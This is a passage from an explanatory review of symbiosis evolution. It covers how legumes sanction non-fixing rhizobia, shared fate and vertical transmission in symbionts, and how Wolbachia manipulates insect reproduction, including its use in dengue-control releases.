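*Medicago* plants do more than withhold resources. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) disrupted the exchange in three ways. They gave some plants bacteria with a broken *nifH* gene, grew others with normal bacteria in an argon atmosphere, and gave a third group normal bacteria and a heavy dose of nitrogen fertiliser. They then measured thousands of proteins and small molecules in the nodules.

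All three treatments reduced the nodules' sugars and their leghaemoglobin, the pink protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. In nodules with the broken gene, starch piled up in the plant's cells. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the plant storing carbon it would otherwise have passed to the bacteria. The plants also made more disease-fighting proteins, including enzymes that build lignin and others that attack microbes.

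Even so, most of the bacteria in nodules with the broken gene survived, so if this was an attack, it was not very deadly. The bacteria also made less nitrogenase and more of the proteins they use to swim and divide, as if preparing to live outside the plant.

The plants also made fewer NCR peptides, the proteins that sterilise bacteria. If peas do the same, it might help explain why nodules that fix nothing contain so many undifferentiated bacteria at 28 days, since the plant would stop feeding the bacteria but also stop turning them into bacteroids. No experiment has tested this.

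### Punishment or ordinary economy

Weyl and colleagues accept that poor rhizobia do badly but dispute that sanctions are the reason. They define sanctions as a host inferring that a symbiont has cheated and punishing it, at some cost to the host. Partner fidelity feedback, as they define it, requires only that a host invest where its own prospects are best. For example, a plant will drop a shaded branch or stop growing a root in poor soil, even though neither the branch nor the soil has cheated. The Harvard Gazette's account describes a cheating symbiont as another setback of this kind.

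Weyl and colleagues modelled the host as an employer who cannot fully observe how hard an employee works, and found that punishment that reduces the host's own fitness was unlikely to evolve from scratch. One difficulty is that a plant that punishes a strain at a loss to itself leaves fewer of those bacteria in the soil, which benefits every plant that later grows there, including those that did not punish the strain.

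The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Kiers and colleagues replied that Weyl's group had misunderstood sanctions. Kiers's group saw them as an efficient way of distributing resources that happens to lower the fitness of poor partners. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Kiers et al*, agreed with this description and said it was what they meant by feedback. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) also treat the loss to uncooperative symbionts as a by-product of selective allocation. A sanction as defined earlier need not leave the plant worse off, so legumes do impose sanctions. It is still unclear whether any part of the response evolved because bacteria cheat.

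Showing that cheats lose fitness cannot settle this, since both explanations predict it. More useful evidence would show one of three things:

- whether plants also shut down nodules whose bacteria have done nothing wrong;
- whether a plant ever cuts off a nodule when it would have done better to keep feeding it;
- whether the response to a failing nodule differs from the response to other shortages.

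Weyl's group predicted that plants would shut down nodules when rhizobia stop fixing nitrogen, and also when the soil supplies enough of it, even if the bacteria are still working. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close to a direct test of the second case, and the evidence favours Weyl's group. The fertilised plants had normal bacteria and plenty of nitrogen, yet they reduced the proteins that support the partnership and increased those for defence, much as the plants with non-fixing bacteria did. If the defence proteins had increased only in response to non-fixing bacteria, they might have looked like punishment. Instead, they seem to be part of how *Medicago* closes a nodule, whatever the reason.

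The pea experiments also give little support to costly punishment. A plant that punished bacteria for fixing too little nitrogen would do so whether or not it had a better strain, but peas spare a middling strain when they need its nitrogen, as a plant managing its own supply should. None of the experiments has shown that cutting off a nodule leaves the plant worse off.

But the soybeans' response was more specific than the usual reaction to infertile soil. A legume short of nitrogen normally lets more oxygen into its nodules, whereas in the argon experiment the non-fixing nodules let in less. Weyl and colleagues note that this interpretation assumes plants cannot sense nitrogen gas itself. If they can, the soybeans might have been reacting to the altered air.

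Underwood and Poole also considered a much simpler mechanism, in which carbon flows to whichever nodule uses the most energy. They rejected it because it would reward a strain that spent its energy on reproduction and fixed no nitrogen, and peas sanction such strains. The plant must combine information about each nodule's output with information about its overall nitrogen supply. Nobody has identified the signal, but Underwood and Poole suggest that abscisic acid, a plant hormone, may be involved.

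They propose looking for mutant peas that cannot sanction, which could also help show how sanctions originated. If the mutants also failed to drop shaded branches or abandon roots in poor soil, sanctions would probably depend on the plant's general machinery. If they failed only to sanction poor rhizobia, it would be more plausible that some of the machinery had evolved to deal with cheats.

Some findings that look like sanctions can be explained without them. In *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti*, larger plants had more rhizobia per nodule, which the researchers took as evidence that the plant adjusts its treatment of rhizobia by degrees, according to how much nitrogen it gets. The relationship was weak, and it was not statistically significant in greenhouse plants. Each plant had only one strain. A plant well supplied with nitrogen grows larger and has more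 carbon for all its nodules, so ordinary feedback could produce the same pattern without the plant comparing strains.

### Why poor strains persist

Poor strains persist despite these sanctions, partly because of the rule that peas seem to use. A poor strain that occupies most of a root system largely escapes sanctions, because the plant needs whatever nitrogen it can get. Once such a strain is common in a patch of soil, it can stay common there. Underwood and Poole suggest that this may have caused some plant lineages to lose the partnership. Comparisons of plant genomes indicate that nodulation has been lost several times, but they do not show that poor bacteria were the reason.

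Sanctions can also fail in legumes that impose them. Brar, Bilodeau and colleagues reported in 2025 that non-fixing bacteria could escape sanctions in alfalfa nodules and grow as parasites, although alfalfa was one of the two species in which Oono and colleagues had found sanctions. New poor strains also keep appearing, because mutations can disable the genes for fixation and non-fixing bacteria can acquire the genes for entering roots from other rhizobia.

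A strain's success also depends on the plant. Guha, Bledsoe and colleagues (2026, *Mutations in legume genes that influence symbiosis create a complex selective landscape*) gave a mixture of 86 strains of rhizobia to normal *Medicago* plants and to 18 mutants with disruptions in genes that affect the partnership. Three of the mutants formed no nodules. Most of the other mutations made the plants do worse, but their effects on the bacteria varied widely. Some bacterial gene variants that did well across many of the mutants did poorly in normal plants. Different strains did best in different plants, so variation among plants could help to preserve variation among bacteria. However, these were severe laboratory mutations, and wild plants probably differ much less.

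Theoretical work suggests that even effective sanctions may not be enough to eliminate less cooperative strains. A strain also competes with strains on other plants, so selection across the whole population can still favour less cooperative ones. Models also predict that if hosts respond to a symbiont's signals as well as its performance, and separate genes control the two, good and poor partners can coexist indefinitely without destroying the mutualism.

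Strains can persist in the soil for years, which creates a problem for farmers who coat seeds with a high-quality strain. *An evolutionary perspective* describes a strain that occupied only 7 per cent of soybean nodules. Five years later, it was still five times as abundant there as where the soybeans had been removed before their nodules broke down. If resident strains occupy most of the nodules, the plants have to depend on them, and the better strain on the seeds gets too little of the root to displace them.

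## Shared fate and vertical transmission

Partners have a shared fate when neither can survive or reproduce unless the other does. An aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria have one, because the bacteria cannot leave to infect other aphids and the aphid breeds poorly without them. By contrast, rhizobia can outlast a plant that starves them, because some of their descendants return to the soil and enter other roots.

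The partners in this definition are particular individuals. Fig trees and fig wasps depend on each other as species, but a tree that loses one wasp can still receive pollen from others, so that tree and that wasp do not share a fate.

Two species can benefit each other without sharing a fate. A soybean and its rhizobia both gain from their exchange, yet the plant survives when it starves a nodule. Shared fate can also arise without any gain. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes how the biologist Kwang Jeon kept a culture of amoebae for five years after bacteria spontaneously infected it. At first, the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and starved more easily. Five years later they carried just as many bacteria and grew normally, but no better than their uninfected ancestors. They had also come to need the bacteria. When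 Jeon swapped nuclei between infected and uninfected amoebae, a nucleus from the infected line could no longer sustain a cell that lacked them.

If only one partner depends on the other, the independent partner can often seriously harm it and lose little. For example, an insect's death usually kills its *Wolbachia*, but many insects do well without the bacterium.

Partner fidelity feedback requires even less than this, only that partners stay together long enough for the effects of help or harm to return. In *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013) engineered yeast that could not recognise partners. One strain needed the nutrient lysine and released another, adenine, while a second strain did the reverse. A cheating strain took lysine, released no adenine, and grew about 2 per cent faster than the cooperators it competed with.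 On a solid surface without added nutrients, the cooperators still outgrew the cheaters within six to eight generations. Partner cells beside a cooperator got adenine, multiplied and supplied it with more lysine, while those beside a cheater did not.

In simulations, shuffling the cells every 12 hours gave the advantage back to the cheaters. Experiments suggested the same, though Momeni and colleagues ran them on two cultures in which cheaters were already increasing, because new mutations had made the results of earlier mixing unpredictable. The strains needed each other's nutrients just as much after the shuffling, but each cell had lost the neighbours it had helped.

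### How much inheritance is enough

Vertical transmission produces shared fate to the extent that a symbiont has no other route to new hosts. Many symbionts use both routes. Let v be the share of a symbiont's descendants that travel in the host's offspring, and 1 − v the share that infects other hosts. A strain that helps its host raises the host's reproduction, and so its own vertical spread, by a proportion g. Helping also cuts its horizontal spread by a proportion c. Compared with a strain that does not help, its total reproduction is

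v(1 + g) + (1 − v)(1 − c)

The helpful strain spreads if this exceeds 1, which simplifies to

vg > (1 − v)c

Suppose that helping raises the host's reproduction by 10 per cent and lowers the symbiont's horizontal spread by 30 per cent. If 90 per cent of the symbiont's descendants travel in the host's offspring (v = 0.9), helping adds 9 per cent to its descendants and removes 3 per cent, so the helpful strain leaves 6 per cent more than its rival. If only half do (v = 0.5), helping adds 5 per cent and removes 15 per cent, so the helpful strain leaves 10 per cent fewer. The two strains leave equal numbers when v is 0.75.

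The loss c can also be negative. If a healthier host sheds more symbionts, helping the host also increases horizontal spread, and a helpful strain can succeed even when v is zero. For this reason, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, think the usual rule that horizontal transmission makes symbionts more harmful works better for parasites than for mutualists. A symbiont may also help with only the part of the host's life that transmits it. *Mutualism in disguise* (2026) describes a mosquito parasite that spreads both horizontally and vertically and promotes the development of its host's eggs.

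### Why few strains must share a host

The condition above assumes that one strain has the host to itself. If several share it, the others also travel in the extra offspring that a helpful strain makes possible, so the gain must be multiplied by relatedness, R:

vRg > (1 − v)c

With ten equally common strains, a helpful strain in the same example would need about 97 per cent of its descendants to travel vertically, up from 75 per cent. Even this figure is optimistic, because it leaves out the competition to grow inside the host that undid cooperation in Sharp and Foster's model. Frank (1994), in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and mutualism*, treated a parasite's competitiveness within the host, the damage it does and its rate of horizontal spread as correlated.

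Competition of this kind may occur in jellyfish that house algae. Wilcox, Sloan and Bissel reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Evolution of Cheating in an Algal:Invertebrate Symbiosis* that algae from old jellyfish harmed new hosts more than algae from young jellyfish did. This could be explained by harmful strains becoming more common as a host ages, but old and young hosts may also differ in other ways.

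A transmission bottleneck, in which very few symbionts pass into each offspring, limits the problem. If a single cell founds the population in a new host, R starts at 1, and only new mutations or later arrivals can lower it. If a few cells found the population, some offspring will by chance receive mostly helpful symbionts and others mostly selfish ones.

Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, gives an example of why differences between groups matter. A cheater leaves two offspring. A cooperator leaves one, but enables every other member of its group to leave one more. In a group of six with one cooperator, the cooperators' share falls from 17 to 6 per cent in one generation. In a group of six with five cooperators, it falls from 83 to 78 per cent. Across both groups, however, it rises from 50 to 54 per cent,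 because the second group grows to 32 members and the first to only 16. If each group had started with three cooperators, the overall share would have fallen to 37.5 per cent.

### Experiments that changed the route

In 1991, Bull, Molineux and Rice tested how transmission affects a filamentous phage, a virus that infects bacteria without killing them. Infected cells release new viruses and also pass the infection to their daughter cells. Variants that were gentler on their hosts became more common when the researchers blocked infection of new cells, while harsher variants became more common when they allowed it. According to Shapiro and colleagues, filamentous phages that carry antibiotic-resistance genes can evolve to benefit their hosts more over repeated transfers.

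Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, then alternated the two routes by forcing every virus to infect new hosts at set intervals and preventing it from doing so in between. The trade-off is between how fast the virus reproduces and how much it spares the host.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, applied the same idea to a partnership that is normally beneficial. Jellyfish usually pick up their algae from seawater, so theory predicts that the algae should be parasites. In the laboratory, they passed algae from parent to offspring in one treatment and between unrelated hosts in another. The horizontally transmitted algae multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. But the most harmful algae also limited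 their own success by damaging their hosts, which may partly explain why wild jellyfish have useful algae.

A symbiont can quickly become harmful when its transmission route changes. Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, found that bacteria living in amoebae became more infectious and more virulent when they had to reach new hosts to survive. Their genomes changed, as did the activity of the genes they use to interact with the host.

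Shapiro and colleagues got a less clear result with M13, another filamentous phage. They grew infected *E. coli* through 20 rounds of transfer, with 18 replicate cultures in each treatment. At each transfer, they added no uninfected bacteria, added enough to make up about 1 per cent or about 50 per cent of the culture, or replaced all the bacteria with uninfected ones. M13 sped up bacterial growth from the start, so the partnership was already a mutualism under these conditions.

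Infected bacteria evolved the fastest growth when the virus M13 could pass both to daughter cells and to new hosts. But when the researchers put the same viruses into the ancestral bacteria, the viruses no longer helped. The partnership probably looked beneficial only because the bacteria had adapted to their own viruses. When the virus had no new hosts to infect, 15 of the 18 cultures no longer yielded any virus. It may have disappeared because daughter cells sometimes fail to inherit it. Vertical transmission can protect a symbiont only if the offspring reliably receive it.

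### Choice by a plant, feedback in a flower

Biologists disagree about whether legumes punish poor partners or merely economise, and there is a similar dispute about yuccas, which abort flowers that contain mostly the young of cheating moths. Some biologists call this choice by the plant. Weyl and colleagues count it as feedback because yuccas also drop flowers that researchers have damaged by hand, which suggests that abortion is an ordinary response to injury.

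Other researchers proposed counting a response specific to cheating as choice and a response to general stress as feedback. Shou questions this test because any response to cheats that plants evolved would probably use existing reactions to stress, so abortion could be a response to cheating even though injury also triggers it.

Shou's solution is to specify which units are interacting. A unit can be anything that survives or grows separately from similar things, and a flower qualifies because the plant can drop one and keep the rest. The whole plant exercises choice among its larvae, since it favours some over others that are equally within its reach. The relationship between one flower and its larvae involves only feedback, because the flower cannot treat them differently and they all die with it. Dropping a flower fits both descriptions, and biologists should not count it as two mechanisms.

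The peas in the previous section fit this scheme well. They choose among nodules across the root system, but a good strain that shares a nodule with a bad one suffers along with it. The scheme does not settle the other half of the dispute, which was whether either response evolved because partners cheated.

Shou also applies it to mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from bacteria, and keep some DNA of their own. Using this DNA for the cell's benefit can slow its copying, so faulty copies that do less work sometimes multiply faster. The traditional explanation for why they don't take over is that organisms with many faulty copies leave fewer offspring. If that were the only check, a woman with a mixture of working and faulty copies could expect her children to be, on average, at least as badly affected as she is.

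Several checks act earlier. As fruit flies form eggs, mitochondria with mostly working DNA multiply faster than the others. Cells also digest faulty mitochondria. In birds and mammals, most developing egg cells die, and some biologists suspect that this removes faulty mitochondria. Each egg cell also inherits its mitochondrial DNA through a bottleneck, which makes the cells differ more, so their deaths can remove bad copies more effectively. These checks protect the mitochondrial lineage but destroy many individual mitochondria.

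### When growth alone sustains the exchange

*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction* tests how well feedback alone can keep a mutualism stable, without inheritance, choice or sanctions. The model pairs one plant with one fungus for ten time steps. The plant collects carbon easily, the fungus collects phosphorus easily, and each may be able to collect some of the other's nutrient. Each either gives its partner a fixed percentage of the nutrient it collects easily or takes that same nutrient from its partner. It then grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of.

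Suppose a plant can collect only carbon and a fungus only phosphorus, and each gives the other half of what it collects. Both grow by half at each step, and after ten steps they are about 58 times their original size. If the plant gives only 40 per cent, it keeps extra carbon that it cannot use, because phosphorus limits its growth. After one step, the plant has grown from 1 to 1.5, as before, but the fungus has reached only 1.4. The smaller fungus then supplies less phosphorus, so after two steps the plant is at 2.2 instead of 2.25. Holding back carbon has harmed the plant by slowing the fungus's growth, even though the fungus did not retaliate.

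The researchers let these percentages evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of the two partners' ability to supply themselves. In 66 per cent of the combinations, a stable exchange benefited both partners. In another 8 per cent, the stable range included both mutualism and parasitism, and in 25 per cent no exchange was stable and one or both species died out. Mutualism was always possible if neither partner could collect the other's nutrient at more than 75 per cent efficiency, and no exchange was stable if either could do so at 95 per cent or more. The starting point also mattered, because when both partners began by taking, each gained by damaging a partner that was damaging it, and the escalation usually ended in extinction.

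These percentages depend on a lenient definition, since a range counted as stable or semi-stable if one of 36 simulations stayed in it for 500 generations. The model also leaves out rival fungi on the same root. It therefore shows that feedback can be enough for a single pair, but the arithmetic for ten strains still applies to a crowded root.

### What shared fate leaves undecided

Two partners can depend on each other completely and still have conflicting interests in how to divide what they produce. In the trade model, the evolutionarily stable exchange was also the best one for a partner only when both were equally poor at supplying themselves. As either became more self-sufficient, the best exchanges for the plant and the fungus differed more, and the stable one generally matched neither. Shared fate rules out divisions that destroy one partner, but it allows many unequal ones.

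It also does not determine which partner controls reproduction. In humans, mitochondria pass only from mothers to children, and fertilised animal eggs digest those that arrive with the sperm. A man's mitochondria therefore share his fate while he lives, but leave no descendants however many children he has. Selection on a symbiont that only mothers pass on favours daughters over sons, and some *Wolbachia* strains skew their hosts' offspring towards daughters. Inherited symbionts can also lose the genes they need to reproduce alone, as many bacteria that live in insects have.

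Two viruses lost some of that independence in the laboratory. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment in which James Bull and Joel Sachs made two phages, f1 and IKe, share the same bacteria for 50 rounds. Each phage carried resistance to a different antibiotic, so only bacteria with both survived. Sharing a host harmed the phages at first. By the end, f1 was producing 50 times as many copies as before and IKe 1,000 times as many, and the two genomes often travelled in one protein shell. IKe gained more by this measure, but by about round 20 it could no longer make its own coat and could reach a new host only in one made by f1.

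## How inherited Wolbachia bacteria manipulate their hosts' reproduction

Inheritance alone does not make a symbiont benign. Many strains of *Wolbachia*, an inherited bacterium that infects about half of all insect species, kill some of their hosts' offspring or change their sex. Mature sperm do not carry the bacteria, so sons do not pass them on, just as they do not pass on their mitochondria. A strain therefore loses nothing when a son dies or becomes sterile, and it gains if his loss leaves infected daughters better off than uninfected ones.

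### Four manipulations

Two of the four manipulations produce extra daughters directly. In feminisation, known only in a few insects and in isopods such as woodlice, genetically male embryos develop into functional females. *Single-cell genome analysis of a feminizing Wolbachia in Eurema butterflies* (2025) traced one feminising strain to the same origin as strains that kill males. The other manipulation is parthenogenesis, or reproduction without fertilisation. In wasps, fertilised eggs normally become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, but some strains of *Wolbachia* make the unfertilised eggs develop into daughters too.

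In male killing, infected sons die, usually as embryos. Killing a son does not in itself spread the bacteria, so it benefits them only if it helps his sisters. Newly hatched ladybirds, for example, eat their dead brothers, which gives infected daughters a first meal that uninfected ones lack. Sisters may also have fewer rivals for food and a lower risk of inbreeding. *Uncovering the hidden players in Lepidoptera biology* (2018) points out that these benefits are hard to find in butterflies and moths, because many of the species studied lay their eggs singly.

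The fourth manipulation, cytoplasmic incompatibility, is the most common. Bacteria in an infected male's testes alter his sperm before it matures. If he mates with an uninfected female, some or all of the embryos die. If the female carries the same strain, the bacteria in her eggs undo the damage and the embryos live. In experiments that put *Wolbachia* genes into insects, the gene *cifB* causes the deaths and *cifA* prevents them. Infected males thus reduce the number of offspring uninfected females have, which gives infected females a relative advantage.

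### When incompatibility spreads

The benefit of incompatibility depends on how many males are infected. Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg (2022), in *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common*, use a model with two main quantities. Infection lowers a female's egg production by a fraction s_f, and a mating between an infected male and an uninfected female loses a fraction s_h of the eggs. If a share p of the population is infected, mating is random and mothers always transmit the bacteria, then the relative fitness of each kind of female is:

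infected: 1 − s_f

uninfected: 1 − s_h·p

Infection spreads when p exceeds s_f / s_h. Suppose infection reduces egg production by 10 per cent (s_f = 0.1) and an incompatible mating loses 90 per cent of the eggs (s_h = 0.9). The threshold is then 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. The table shows the results for females who would each lay 100 eggs if uninfected.

| Share infected | Surviving eggs, infected female | Surviving eggs, uninfected female | Share infected in the next generation |
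|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 95.5 | 4.7% |
| 11.1% | 90 | 90 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 90 | 82 | 21.5% |
| 50% | 90 | 55 | 62.1% |
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 100% |

An infection that starts at 20 per cent passes 95 per cent within 11 generations. One that starts at 5 per cent dies out.

The last row shows why the choice of baseline matters. Once every male is infected, an infected female leaves nine times as many offspring as an uninfected one would, but only because the bacterium harms uninfected females. Without *Wolbachia*, every female would have 100 surviving eggs, so the infection has left them all 10 per cent worse off. A biologist who cured a few females and put them back would wrongly conclude that *Wolbachia* was extremely valuable to its host.

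In practice, infected females do not always pass on the bacteria. If 5 per cent of an infected female's eggs lack them, the threshold in this example rises to about 17 per cent. A harmful infection can cross the threshold by chance in a small population, but is unlikely to do so in a larger one. Turelli and colleagues simulated the arrival of a single infected female in a population of 1,000 females, with incompatibility killing every affected embryo. An infection that reduced egg production by 5 per cent took over in 0.2 per cent of cases, one that reduced it by 1 per cent in about 2.4 per cent, and one that increased it by 1 per cent in about 5 per cent.

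They conclude that many natural infections probably spread because they help their hosts. Part of their evidence is how fast infections spread. One strain moved through populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in California and Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, presumably because people carried a few infected flies long distances. A few flies could start a new local infection only if it did not have to reach a threshold frequency before it could spread. Kriesner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans*, describe how one variant spread through Australian flies and a second followed. The first caused no incompatibility, so it must have spread some other way.

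### Pushing mosquitoes over the threshold

Public health programmes use this effect to control dengue. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which transmits the virus, does not naturally carry *Wolbachia*. Researchers injected its embryos with wMel, a strain from fruit flies that makes the mosquitoes much less able to transmit dengue. Because wMel also harms the mosquitoes, it spreads on its own at only about 100 metres a year. The programmes therefore release infected mosquitoes until the bacterium is common enough to persist.

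Releases of the same line of mosquitoes had very different results in two neighbouring Brazilian cities. In Niterói, about four years after releases ended, at least 95 per cent of *Aedes aegypti* in every monitored neighbourhood carried the *Wolbachia* strain wMel (Anders, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases*). In Rio de Janeiro, the programme released 67 million mosquitoes between 2017 and 2019, but wMel reached only 32 per cent on average. The city's mosquito population then crashed in May 2022, probably because of a new larvicide. Uninfected mosquitoes recovered within weeks, but infected ones did not. Thirty months after the crash, fewer than 10 per cent of the mosquitoes sampled in 12 neighbourhoods carried wMel (Padilha, Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Wolbachia introgression in Rio de Janeiro remains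 at sub-optimal levels*).

Padilha and colleagues suspect that wMel makes eggs less viable, which would slow the recovery of infected mosquitoes after a population crash. Anders and colleagues think releases in Rio may have been too uneven, because parts of the city are complex and insecure. Both explanations are consistent with an infection threshold, since a crash that hits infected mosquitoes harder can push wMel back below it, and patchy releases may never take some neighbourhoods above it.

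Where wMel does establish itself, it reduces disease. Reported dengue in Niterói was 89 per cent lower after the releases than in the ten years before them. Most of the people who made this before-and-after comparison work for the World Mosquito Program, which developed the strategy. But randomised trials have also found reductions. In one in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, the releases cut confirmed dengue by 77 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026) describes another in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, where blood tests of more than 5,700 children showed about 69 per cent fewer dengue and chikungunya infections in the neighbourhoods with releases.

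Singapore releases only males, which do not pass on the bacteria, so their only effect is to stop wild females' eggs from hatching. In a randomised trial there, *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence* (2026) recorded 11 dengue cases per 100,000 residents in the areas with releases and 37 in the others, although the two groups had started with nearly equal rates. The method fails if infected females establish the strain in the wild, because local females would then become compatible with the released males and their eggs would hatch again. Researchers therefore irradiated the mosquitoes to sterilise any females left among them.

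### What competition between strains favours

Incompatibility helps an infection displace uninfected hosts, but it does not help one strain displace another. Timothy Prout and Michael Turelli each showed this mathematically in 1994. Suppose two strains are compatible, so males with one do not harm the eggs of females with the other. The first strain causes incompatibility, and females carrying it produce 90 eggs each. The second still protects eggs but has lost the ability to cause incompatibility, and its females produce 95. Males with the first strain ruin the eggs of uninfected females, which benefits both strains equally. Because its females produce five more eggs, the second strain can grow from 1 per cent of infections to half of them in about 85 generations.

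In general, selection among compatible strains favours whichever has the highest F(1 − μ), where F is the relative number of eggs its females lay and μ is the fraction of those eggs that lack the bacteria. The strength of incompatibility is not in this expression, so strains should evolve to harm females less and enter eggs more reliably, while selection does not stop mutations from weakening incompatibility. The exception is a population divided into small groups, where strong incompatibility can benefit mainly a strain's own relatives. Even there, a gain in egg production of about 0.1% is usually enough to outweigh this benefit.

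Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, saw the first part of this prediction happen in California. In laboratory tests of *Drosophila simulans* in the late 1980s and early 1990s, infected females laid about 19 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Among flies descended from those collected in 2004, infected females laid about 10 per cent more. The researchers then used repeated crosses to combine the 1988 bacteria with the newer flies' nuclear genes, and the newer bacteria with the 1988 flies' nuclear genes. Egg numbers depended mainly on which bacteria the flies carried, so most of the change had happened in *Wolbachia*. Incompatibility had not detectably changed. When young infected males mated with uninfected females, about 92 per cent of the eggs still died.

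The change in the wild was probably smaller. Weeks and colleagues reanalysed earlier egg counts from wild-caught females and found that infected females laid on average 8 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones in 1988–1989 and 3 per cent more in 1992–1993, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They estimate that the new variants have had an advantage of about 5 per cent in nature. At least when measured in the laboratory, the infection went from harmful to beneficial in about 200 fly generations.

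If selection within a species does not maintain incompatibility, something else must explain why it is common. Turelli and colleagues argue that the explanation is the movement of *Wolbachia* between species, through hybrid matings, parasitic wasps or shared food plants. Strains that cause incompatibility become more common within their hosts, which gives them more chances to jump to a new species. They also persist longer when changing conditions make the infection temporarily harmful. Jumps seem to be fairly frequent, since at least eight fly species, whose lineages began to diverge about 25 million years ago, acquired closely related strains within roughly the last 15,000 years. *Wolbachia* passes almost entirely through mothers within a species, but over thousands of years its success also depends on reaching new host species.

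The hypothesis predicts that strains without incompatibility should mostly be recent descendants of strains with it, and a comparison of 71 *Wolbachia* genomes broadly supports this. It also predicts that strains causing incompatibility will usually be more common in their hosts, which rice planthoppers only partly bear out. *Wolbachia-mediated reproductive manipulation in rice planthoppers* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a strain causing complete incompatibility infects 99 per cent of one species, while a strain that causes none but increases egg production infects fewer than half of another. But in a third species, a strain with weak or no incompatibility and almost no effect on egg production infects 90 per cent, perhaps because of a benefit that nobody has measured.

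### Hosts that rescue their sons

Male killing creates strong selection for host genes that stop it. Every butterfly has one father and one mother, so if there are 100 females for each male, the average male has 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A host gene that keeps sons alive will then spread very quickly.

In Samoa, a gene that protects males from *Wolbachia* spread through the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*. In 2001, 99 per cent of the females carried a male-killing strain and there was about one male per 100 females. By 2006 the sexes were equally common. Hornett, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Sex Ratio Distorter Suppression Affects a 25 cM Genomic Region*, found new gene variants around the locus that protects males and concluded that an immigrant butterfly had probably brought in the protective gene. In their model, a gene that arrived in a single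 male reached 95 per cent frequency within 10 to 15 generations.

The bacterium could still kill males. Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population*, crossed infected females from the Polynesian island of Moorea, who normally produce only daughters, with males from Southeast Asia, where infected sons survive. One line produced 29 sons and 43 daughters. When the researchers mated such daughters with Moorean males, the next generation had 6 sons and 38 daughters. Bacteria from Southeast Asia also began killing males again after their hosts were crossed with Moorean males for two generations. The results fit a single dominant host gene that blocks the killing.

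Resistance took a long time to evolve, even though its advantage was huge. The shortage of males in Samoa had lasted more than a century, or about 400 generations. In *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (2019), Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues tested whether the delay arose because resistance required several mutations in different parts of the genome, but they traced resistance to one region. The delay may instead have arisen because suitable mutations are rare.

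Resistance did not get rid of the infection either. It stopped one manipulation, but the surviving sons still cause a second, incompatibility, when they mate with uninfected females. As a result, *Wolbachia* still infects nearly all the butterflies.

Plants have a similar conflict with their mitochondria, which most plants pass on only through seeds. Mutations in mitochondrial DNA can stop a plant making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. If a plant normally leaves as many offspring through pollen as through seeds, a mitochondrial mutation that abolishes its pollen but increases its seeds by 5 per cent, using the resources saved, will spread, because it was never passed on through pollen. Genes in the nucleus are passed on through both seeds and pollen, so they lose nearly half their descendants. As with the butterflies, selection then favours nuclear genes that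 restore male function. The monkey flowers mentioned earlier have such restorers, as do most known cases of this sterility. Male killing harms the host more, because a male-sterile plant can still produce seeds, while a dead son has no offspring at all.

### Dependence with and without a benefit

Bed bugs feed only on blood, which doesn't contain enough B vitamins, so they get some from their *Wolbachia*. In *Effects of Wolbachia elimination and B-vitamin supplementation on bed bug development*, Hickin, Kakumanu and Schal (2022) found that removing the bacteria made bed bugs grow more slowly, die more often and lay fewer eggs. Adding B vitamins to the blood restored normal development, survival and hatching, but only partly restored body size and egg number. According to *Co-speciation in bedbug Wolbachia parallel the pattern in nematode hosts* (2018), this strain does not manipulate its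 host's reproduction. It can make the vitamin biotin because it acquired the genes for it from another bacterium that infected the same insects.

Some *Ostrinia* moths also need their *Wolbachia*, for a very different reason. The bacterium kills sons by reducing the activity of a gene that male embryos need. When biologists cure infected mothers with antibiotics, their sons survive but their daughters die, although moths of the same species from uninfected lineages have both sons and daughters. Hornett, Kageyama and Hurst describe one possible explanation in their 2022 review, *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts*. The bacterium makes infected embryos develop as females, so the infected lineages may have lost their own gene for female development.

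Removing *Wolbachia* harms both bed bugs and moths, but the moths' need for the bacterium, like that of Jeon's amoebae for theirs, does not show that they gained from it. If their ancestors had never carried *Wolbachia*, bed bugs would lack vitamins, while the moths would have sons as well as daughters.

An inherited symbiont's interests match its host's only through the offspring that pass the symbiont on. A bed bug's sons benefit from the bacteria's vitamins because the whole brood receives them. If a mutation let the bacteria help daughters by harming sons, inheritance through the egg would not stop it from spreading.

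## Genome loss in the inherited bacteria of insects

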